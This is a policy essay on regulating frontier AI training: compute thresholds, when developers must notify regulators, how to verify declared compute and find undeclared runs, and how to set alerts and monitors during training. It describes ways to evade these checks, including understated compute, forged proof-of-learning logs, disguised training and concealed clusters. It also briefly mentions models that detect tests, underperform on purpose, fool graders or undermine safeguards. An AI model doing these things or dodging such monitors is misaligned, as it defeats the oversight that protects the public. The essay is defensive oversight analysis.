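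The proposed rule allows two exemptions. Developers need not count models and datasets that others have released openly. Regulators might still count a developer's own recent releases, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and continue training it without counting the earlier work. Developers may also leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage safety work. This exemption is hard to apply because much safety training also makes a model more useful. A company would have to justify each exemption in an auditable report.

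The European count is easier to apply to a single model, but the wider count seems better for a whole program, because the teacher belongs to the program and may be its most capable model. If developers report each item separately, as Casper and colleagues also recommend, an overseer doesn't have to choose between the counts in advance. It can add up the items under any rule and recalculate old totals when the rule changes.

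### When the duty to notify begins

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that the model will. The second condition matters more because the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before pretraining starts. If that estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

A model can also start below the threshold and cross it later. For the model whose training compute grew from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks would begin when the company could reasonably foresee that its planned RL would take the model over the threshold. The company might already be selling the model by then.

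Outsiders cannot easily tell when a company knows something about its own plans. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for these "knowledge points" in a model's development, using the little public information available and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. It estimates that developers can be sufficiently certain one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. Elsewhere it says that companies typically decide how much compute to allocate three to four weeks before training, and it recommends that point for a first notice.

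The difference affects whether the overseer hears before the run or during it. A company that knows four weeks ahead must notify the Commission at least two weeks before training starts. If it knows only one week ahead, it can wait until a week after the start, when the 56-day run in the example would be one-eighth complete. A company could also gain time by delaying its final decision, so an overseer would do better to tie the deadline to a dated event, such as budget approval or the reservation of chips.

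Erben and colleagues recommend two further notices, a more detailed one when training ends and another when the model is final. They concede that the early notice has limited value for judging risk because there is no trained model to examine. But it gives the overseer a record of the plan and time to prepare. If finding experts and setting up tests takes four weeks, an overseer first notified when the model is finished can't start testing until four weeks later.

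In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company doesn't have to publish its report on the model until deployment, so the law doesn't require public notice of the training run itself.

The European duty may apply even to a model that a company never releases, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise. The teacher model in the example took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, six times the European threshold, and whether the duty applied to it would depend on how the company used it.

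### When an update counts as a new model

Developers change their models constantly, and a rule that treated every change as a new model would produce more notices than the overseer could handle. The European Commission counts everything the same developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, including later versions already on the market, and only a new pretraining run starts a new model.

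This definition suits an overseer who follows a program over its lifetime. The program's file stays open, its compute keeps adding up, and the developer has to keep assessing risk and updating its documents. But a developer can add a great deal of RL to an old pretrained model and release something far more capable without sending a new notice. Unless the overseer also asks to be told about major upgrades, it may not learn of them until the developer announces them publicly.

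California instead requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. This covers upgrades, but the law does not define "substantially", so developers make the first judgement about which changes qualify.

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model that took 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the European count, a third is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer would have to train the model on nearly 13 trillion tokens to use that much. Training on the ten billion tokens in the example would use less than a thousandth of that amount.

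If the customer does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For this model, that is less than a quarter of the limit that would apply if the customer had the figure or an estimate. Developers seldom publish their compute. However, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today.

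A third of the compute is a rough measure of how much a model has changed. A short round of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests while using far less compute than that. SB 1047 had a second, lower threshold for further work on models it already covered. Casper and colleagues see the appeal of that approach, because a modest amount of further work can substantially change what a capable model does.

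### The case for compute, and the objections

Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, but not how capable the model will be. Erben and colleagues argue that compute also tracks capability, though imperfectly, and that outsiders can check it, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. They find that other measures do worse on these points. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold excludes small companies and universities from oversight. Checking a developer's figure is a separate problem, but a developer would struggle to hide 10,000 chips running for two months from everyone who sells, houses or powers them.

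Capability is closer to what an overseer cares about, but testing it requires a trained model. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. And a company would have little reason to get the best performance out of its model during a test if a high score brought more regulation.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the low estimate, and in less than seven months at the high estimate. This range is too wide to predict with confidence how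 long a given threshold will last.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies build bigger ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Many of them would be well behind the most advanced models. Each developer can argue for an exemption, but the Commission then has to assess the argument and decide, which takes time its staff could spend on more dangerous models.

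The link between training compute and ability has also weakened. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company relied less on a giant pretraining run and more on reinforcement learning. A ranking by training compute would have put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and this extra computation doesn't count toward training compute.

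The power to update a threshold helps only if someone uses it. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

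Experts also disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Erben and colleagues want regulators to see what is coming at the frontier, where training runs keep getting larger. They would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, review it twice a year, and use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a threshold that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. Barnett, who wants to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain level of danger, expects that governments would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, because reaching that level would take less compute.

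A threshold that rises as frontier models improve seems more practical than a fixed one for choosing which programs to review, because reviewers are scarce and new risks should appear first in the most advanced models. However, it would release older frontier models from oversight while they were still dangerous, and smaller companies could soon build equally capable ones. Society may have adapted by then, as Erben and colleagues suggest, but an overseer should check that before ending its review.

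Another reply is to regulate the company. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, since two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning. If the rules cover OpenAI, it does not matter whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5. They would also cover the teacher model and the company's other internal models, as well as the ones it sells.

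Revenue is an easy company test to apply because accountants already check it, but it is a poor guide to AI development. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything, while a large retailer with one ordinary model can have enormous revenue. California excludes the retailer from its fuller duties by requiring companies to meet both a revenue test and a training-compute test. But the law does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, however capable those models are, and a start-up above that threshold has only the lighter duties.

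Casper and colleagues propose separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. A developer can hold down its compute by paying people to write training data, or hold down its costs by having models write it, but doing both is harder. An overseer could apply the same approach to companies, covering any that spends more than a set amount a year on developing AI or trains a model above the compute line. It would still need a power like the Commission's to designate an exceptional model that meets neither test. Compute would then be best used to identify early on which of a covered company's programs is the largest.

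### What to record at registration

Once a program is covered, the overseer needs a baseline. The notice that developers send the European Commission contains little more than a compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how they reached it. From that the overseer can tell that a model is large, but not what the developer wants it for or what capabilities the developer expects it to have.

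Developers already have most of the missing information. Erben and colleagues would add the length of the run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic design of the model, which is enough to make a second estimate of the compute. The Commission strongly advises developers to describe their data, training techniques, expected tool use and forecast benchmark results, but only when they argue that a model should be exempt. The companies with the most capable models have no reason to make that argument, so the Commission gets the least information about those models.

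A useful baseline would have five entries, shown here for the 200-billion-parameter model.

| Entry | What the developer records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Each stage separately, with a range and both methods of estimation | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, on 10,000 chips for 56 days; 1.6 × 10²⁵ for RL; the teacher's 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Purpose | Intended users and uses, including any inside the company | A coding assistant for customers, which will also help write the company's next training software |
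| Expected capabilities | Forecast scores on named tests, with the reasons for them | Likely to match the teacher at programming; a one in five chance of exceeding it at hacking |
| Safeguards | What will be in place, by which stage, and who is responsible | No internet access during RL; a monitor on every internal session before staff start to use the model |
| Review dates | The stages at which the developer will compare the results with the plan | Before pretraining, after it, before internal deployment and before release |

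The capability forecast would be the hardest entry to write and perhaps the most valuable. Developers already run small trials to predict how a larger model will perform. Their forecasts will often be wrong, but a large error is informative. If a company expected a model to be mediocre at hacking and it turns out to be excellent, the company has misunderstood something about its own training, and a reviewer should ask what. Without a dated forecast, staff can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

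The purpose entry can reveal a change that doesn't affect compute. For example, a company might register a model as a customer assistant and later let it modify the code that trains its successor. The model would be the same size and might have the same test scores, but it would have far more opportunity to do damage.

Safeguards need to be specific enough for an outsider to check. If a company promises only "appropriate monitoring", a reviewer can't tell whether it kept the promise. Tying each safeguard to a stage of the program helps, because a monitor that starts at release would miss two months of internal deployment before it. Reviews should follow stages too, since training schedules slip and a calendar date could arrive before there is anything to review. The overseer can also set a latest date for each review so that a delayed program doesn't go unexamined for a year.

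Developers may still be tempted to pad their compute estimates to avoid alerts. Separate figures for each stage make this harder, because a padded number has to agree with the number of chips, the length of the run and the size of the model. Developers should be free to revise any entry, provided the original stays on file.

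## Checking what developers declare

The developer supplies everything in the baseline, so an overseer who relies on it has to check that the declared compute is correct and that the developer has declared every run the rules cover. Records help a great deal in checking a doubtful figure, but much less in finding an undeclared run, because there is no declaration to compare them with.

Governments currently rely mostly on what AI developers tell them about their training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and found that all three relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical means of verifying that the reported figures were accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs.

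### Recalculating a declared figure

Suppose a developer declares a run on 50,000 chips that lasted 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's widely used H100, and on average the chips achieved 40 per cent of it. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the training compute was

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An inspector can check the number of chips and the dates fairly easily. Utilisation, the 40 per cent, is harder to pin down. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent. Over that range the answer triples:

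| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 0.97 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

If a developer declared utilisation of 25 per cent instead of 40, with the same chips and dates, this run would fall just below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The error would make no difference in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵, because utilisation would have to be under 3 per cent for the run to fall below it. It makes sense for an inspector to work out how large an error would have to be to matter before asking for sensitive records.

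The peak speed needs checking too, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit rating in its calculation, the true total at 40 per cent utilisation would be 3.1 × 10²⁶.

The size of the model and its training data provide another estimate of training compute. If the model has 400 billion active parameters, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train it on about 65 trillion tokens. At 25 per cent utilisation, the chips would have processed only about 40 trillion. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That margin is far too wide near a threshold, because a tenfold error could hide the difference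 between runs at the American and European thresholds. Smaller mismatches should at least lead to questions.

The two estimates can also match when the developer's token count is false. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by comparing the number of tokens the chips process each second with the most the chips could process for a model of that size, so a false token count would make the utilisation figure false too. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own numbers cannot reliably expose fraud. To do so reliably, the authority or someone it trusts needs access to the hardware.

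### Records that an inspector can compare

A large training run leaves traces in several departments and often in other companies. For the 50,000-chip run, an inspector could ask for the following:

| Evidence | What it should show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records and a count on site | 50,000 chips of the declared type | Which of them took part in the run |
| Job logs | Start and end dates, chips in use, interruptions | Whether the developer has altered the logs |
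| Cloud invoices | 108 million chip-hours | How hard the chips worked |
| Electricity readings | About 108 gigawatt-hours | What the chips were computing |
| Checkpoints and training data | A sequence of saved models that an inspector can partly recompute | Whether other runs took place |

The electricity figure assumes that each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about a kilowatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same ratio, estimating that 10,000 H100-class chips draw 10 megawatts. If the developer had declared only 30,000 chips, the expected reading would be 65 gigawatt-hours, and a reading of 108 would need an explanation, which might be as innocent as another job in the same building. Electricity is useful mainly because the reading can come from the utility company, which has no stake in the result.

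Full logs from every chip would be more than an inspector could review. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips suffers a hardware failure about every half hour. They suggest that regulators accept averages for participation and utilisation, together with the total running time. An inspector could then choose a few days at random and require the developer to produce the full logs for them. This works less well when two jobs share a chip, since current tools cannot measure how much of the chip's utilisation belongs to each.

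Checkpoints allow a different kind of test, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data the model saw between them. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating a thousandth of the example run would take 108,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 500 chips. That is feasible, but *SciCheck* (2026), which describes a system for verifying training runs, notes that researchers have since forged logs that pass this test using fewer resources than honest training. A successful replay is therefore good evidence against mistakes but weaker evidence against deliberate cheating. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had given the overseer a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day it was saved, because this would at least prevent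 anyone from making up the whole sequence afterwards.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Cloud companies are the obvious place to start because, as Ansari points out, they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and over what kind of network, for billing. A customer who rents tens of thousands of closely linked chips for three months is probably training a large model. Banks must establish who their customers are and who owns those customers, and a similar duty on cloud companies would let the regulator identify who is behind the usage.

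These records show the most that a customer could have computed, but some of the rented chips may have done work other than AI training. Software can help to identify the training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, though nobody had systematically tested them on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

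The bigger weakness is that a cloud company and an AI developer can be the same company, as at Google, so a report from the cloud division is another declaration by the developer. Around three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign help to obtain their records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof. This would help honest developers, but it wouldn't reveal a run that a developer wanted to hide.

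Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a regulator could in principle register each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. They think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is 20 times the number in the example, though the chips are presumably spread across more than one site. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

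Satellite images can reveal sites with many chips. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips occupies a small building but needs cooling towers or big water chillers, which look out of place there. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity data are also less useful for finding small data centres, which use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

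At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a month to reach 10²⁵. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for sites that could cross the American threshold at a practical speed, but they are poorly suited to enforcing the European one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and that they cannot rule out hidden sites of even 100,000 chips if the owner tries to conceal them. Spreading training over many sites also weakens any rule based on cluster size.

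A national regulator, though, may be more likely to face a known company training an undeclared model in a known data centre than a secret building. Satellite images would not reveal the training run, but an employee might notice it. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues ask whether it protects them well enough to report undeclared training. In the United States, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) describes a bill that would give informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days. However, the bill covers illegal chip exports, so someone who reported an undeclared training run in California would get nothing from it.

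Informants can explain what a project was for, which a regulator cannot learn from meters. But their silence does not prove that nothing happened, particularly at a small site where few people know about the work.

A released model's performance may also indicate that its developer understated the training compute. Performance generally improves with compute, so a regulator can ask why a model declared at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP performs like others that used ten times as much. The developer may have a good explanation, such as better methods or distillation from a stronger model, so benchmark results are probably only strong enough to justify asking the question. This check doesn't work for models that stay inside the company.

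### Which hardware checks exist

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones that bear most directly on checking a declaration:

| Mechanism | Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|
| Cloud usage records; inspections of data centres | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough checks; near-term for identifying AI training |
| Software that confirms a chip's location | Near-term |
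| Registers of individual chips | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters of the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Chips that certify what program they ran, for a whole training run | Needs research and development |
| Training logs that a cheat could not forge | Needs research and development |
| Chips that start a large run only after several parties approve it | Speculative |

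The most useful mechanisms for a regulator who distrusts the developer are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the people who control the machine can access them. The chip can also certify some facts about its work, but when Ansari wrote in April 2026, it could not yet do so for jobs that use many chips together, as all large training runs do. He cites an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them.

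Mathematical proofs that a computer ran a particular program are not yet practical for AI, including training at this scale. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must solve first.

Location checks have advanced faster. In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-based location tracking its lowest grade for readiness and rated shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as ready. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool is software that runs on the customer's servers, with no locator or off-switch built into the chip, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控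 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Such software may be easier to subvert than secure hardware. Nvidia also plans to visit sites.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. A total of 100,000 is about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of their chips. A House committee passed it in March, but it was still a bill at the end of November, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Both the tool and the bill are meant to keep chips out of China. An AI regulator could use the same data to find large clusters, but the data would not show what chips in approved locations were training.

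Sensors outside the chip might fill part of that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector learned only from examples of the permitted work, idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Two earlier studies had reached 97 and 98 per cent by teaching a detector to recognise training, but the detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent for a disguise the detector had not learned.

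In continuous use, Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held, probes on all 50,000 chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would not need that many probes. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chips, 50 probes placed at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of covering at least one chip in the run. Those probes would raise about six false alarms an hour, but a real run should stand out because it would keep setting off the same probes for weeks.

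The experiment is a long way from a working inspection system. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip. The detector also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making that recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. RL also mixes training with a lot of text generation, which could make the distinction harder to draw.

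A power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding the signal is expensive. This result comes from a model of a data centre and still needs to be tested in a real one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves the site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The inspector would not need to read the data at the time, which makes the proposal attractive where the main objection to monitoring is that it could expose secrets.

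### The price of checking, and what regulators can do now

Developers have good reason to resist some of these checks. Chip counts and running times show roughly what a developer spent, but parameter counts, data quantities and training methods show competitors how it built the model. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer hardware estimates for regulation, even though a parameter estimate can separate the stages of training more precisely. A checkpoint is even more sensitive, because anyone who steals it has a working copy of the model. An inspector should replay it on the developer's own machines or on a cluster that both sides trust, and leave without a copy.

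The overseer's files create risks too. A list of every large AI data centre, with its chips and owner, would interest thieves and saboteurs. Ansari also warns that an oppressive government could misuse a chip register, and that leading companies could use controls on computing power to keep out rivals.

Intrusive checks would achieve very little for most declared runs. A developer that declares 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP has already accepted the European duties, and proving that the true figure was 1.8 × 10²⁶ would change none of them. Demanding architecture details or replaying checkpoints is much easier to justify when a run is close to a threshold, two records conflict, or an informant has made a credible allegation.

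A regulator can start checking a developer's declarations without new hardware. When the developer gives notice, the regulator can ask for the assumptions behind both compute estimates, including the number format, the expected rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest likely running times. It can obtain invoices and electricity readings from the companies that issued them, and send someone to count chips. Inspectors with regular access could do more, but these checks need only occasional visits.

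To look for undeclared runs, an AI regulator could ask a developer to account for all its chip-hours, much as nuclear inspectors track all the declared material in a facility. Suppose the company in the example has 200,000 chips, which provide 432 million chip-hours over 90 days. The declared run used 108 million, and the company attributes 240 million to serving customers and 60 million to experiments. That leaves 24 million chip-hours unaccounted for, less than 6 per cent of the total.

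At 40 per cent utilisation, those missing hours are enough for 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little for another run above the American threshold, but enough for a hidden run more than three times the European threshold. The regulator would also have to test the other entries, since a company could record a training run as customer service. Sales figures and network traffic would help, because 240 million chip-hours of service should have produced a great many answers for paying customers.

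## Setting alerts and deciding whether a run may continue

A developer can declare its chips and plans honestly and still end up with a training run it should stop. The model changes every day, the team changes the tasks and graders, and somebody has to decide which changes are serious enough to interrupt expensive work. Setting an alert settles part of that decision in advance. An alert needs a measurement, a threshold, a specific person to notify when the run crosses it, and an action that person must take. Without the last two, the alert only adds an entry to a log.

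### What can set off an alert

The table gives possible alerts for the 200-billion-parameter coding model from the registration example. The thresholds are illustrative because nobody has enough experience yet to know the right ones.

| Event | Measure | Line | Who hears | Action due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run departs from its plan | Compute used in each stage; changes of grader or purpose | Outside the registered range, or any change of purpose | Overseer and the developer's head of safety | Written explanation from someone outside the team before the next stage |
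| The model is more capable than expected | Scores on the tests named at registration | Above the forecast, for example better than its teacher at hacking | The developer's safety committee, then the overseer | Fuller testing, and stronger safeguards before training continues |
| Flagged behaviour increases | Confirmed violations per million records | Twice the rate at the previous checkpoint | Safety, security and research staff | Read the transcripts that day and pause the tasks involved |
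| A safeguard fails | Whether the monitor is running and the sandbox is closed | A single failure | Staff on call with the power to stop the run | Stop at once; restart after a repair and a test |
| A review falls due | Date, compute used or stage reached | The points set at registration | The reviewers | Run the agreed tests and compare the results with the plan |

The last row resembles the trigger points that developers choose for themselves under the EU's code of practice. An overseer should check where those points fall in the run. Pretraining in the example lasts 56 days, so a developer that tested on the first day of each quarter could finish it without testing.

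OpenAI has published the most about alerts on behaviour. In the system it described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. A run that generates a million records a day would add about 42,000 more if the whole process took the full hour.

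That rule depended on people answering alerts. In September, OpenAI recommended pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a better default because a serious failure may happen at three in the morning or disable the paging system.

By November the company had a central switch, called Control Room, to enforce such decisions (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each research job gets an identity number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the software refuses its requests, at most 35 seconds after the instruction. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses requests from every job. The switch does not depend on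 each experiment's code, which researchers change constantly and might get wrong.

### Where companies draw the line on capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, and only the higher one can delay training. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes, so the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

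Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for that level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

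Deciding whether Astra met these conditions took considerable judgement. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. On that test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In separate work with experts, it constructed an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical, but no particular score determined that classification, and an outsider could reasonably disagree about whether the results covered "many" systems.

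The company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, more than three weeks before it announced a firm conclusion. Other overseers would do well to set their threshold at reasonable suspicion too, because a developer can always find one more test to run before admitting that a model has crossed it.

A test also cannot register further improvement once a model scores 100 per cent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have suggested basing thresholds partly on perplexity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity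 is attractive for tracking a run because developers can calculate it at any checkpoint without designing new tasks.

Perplexity is much less useful for comparing companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. For the first threshold, OpenAI would therefore look at whether people can still monitor the model, which it has found gets harder as models become more capable.

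Capability thresholds also miss a model that behaves worse without becoming more capable. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research subjects, but set no High or Critical level for them. OpenAI says in a policy statement that it later added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal deployment of Astra. Alignment here means how reliably the model does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set.

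Other companies have similar alert arrangements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils at Google DeepMind review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time sent high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that helps choose its directors. All of these people belong to the company or its governing bodies, so an outside overseer who wants to hear about an alert during the run also has to be on the list of people notified.

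### How often to check

If a measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. An overseer can use this to calculate how far below the danger line an alert must be set. The last column assumes a danger line of 100.

| Time between checks | Growth before the next check | Highest safe alert level |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.19 times | 84 |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 59 |
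| One year | 8 times | 12.5 |

A model that measures 59 today could reach 100 by the next quarterly check, so an alert at 59 would leave no time to respond. If the developer needs two months to build safeguards, the overseer must allow for five months of growth, a factor of about 2.4, and set the alert at 42. With annual checks and the same two-month delay, the alert would have to be set at 9, a level at which the model might be far from dangerous.

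Annual review is still reasonable for the rules. OpenAI formally reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, and updates it sooner if a model's capabilities change materially or new connections to other software raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a reviewer who examined the models only once a year would see a different generation each time.

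The calculation only makes sense for a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. It also assumes steady growth, but a new training method could produce several months' progress in a few weeks. One remedy is to tie checks to the amount of training. According to a forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at least once per doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods.

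Under that rule, if the last test in the 56-day pretraining run came at the end, the previous ones would come on days 28, 14 and 7, so half the training would take place between the last two tests. The rest of the program then raises the total from 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than a doubling. Unless efficiency had also improved, the developer could therefore complete all the RL without another test. But the model learns to use tools and to fool its graders during RL, so a check after each fifth of the RL budget would fit the risk better.

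Frequent checks have to be small, because running a full independent evaluation every month would mean testing constantly. It makes more sense to run a short set of tests monthly and save the full evaluation for a surprising result or a change of stage.

A waiting period would give reviewers time to evaluate a new model fully before it began speeding up work on the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

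### What false alarms cost

Suppose an RL run generates a million records a day, each a transcript of one attempt at a task, and 10 of them contain something bad. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad records and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones. Each day it flags 9 bad records and about 1,000 good ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

If each flag takes ten minutes to read, reviewing them all takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would clear about 110 false alarms for every real one, and after weeks of this they would start to clear them quickly. A rule that paused the run for each unanswered flag would stop it about 42 times an hour. The developer could make the monitor flag fewer records, but it would then probably miss more bad ones, and under OpenAI's guidelines for training, monitors should catch nearly everything.

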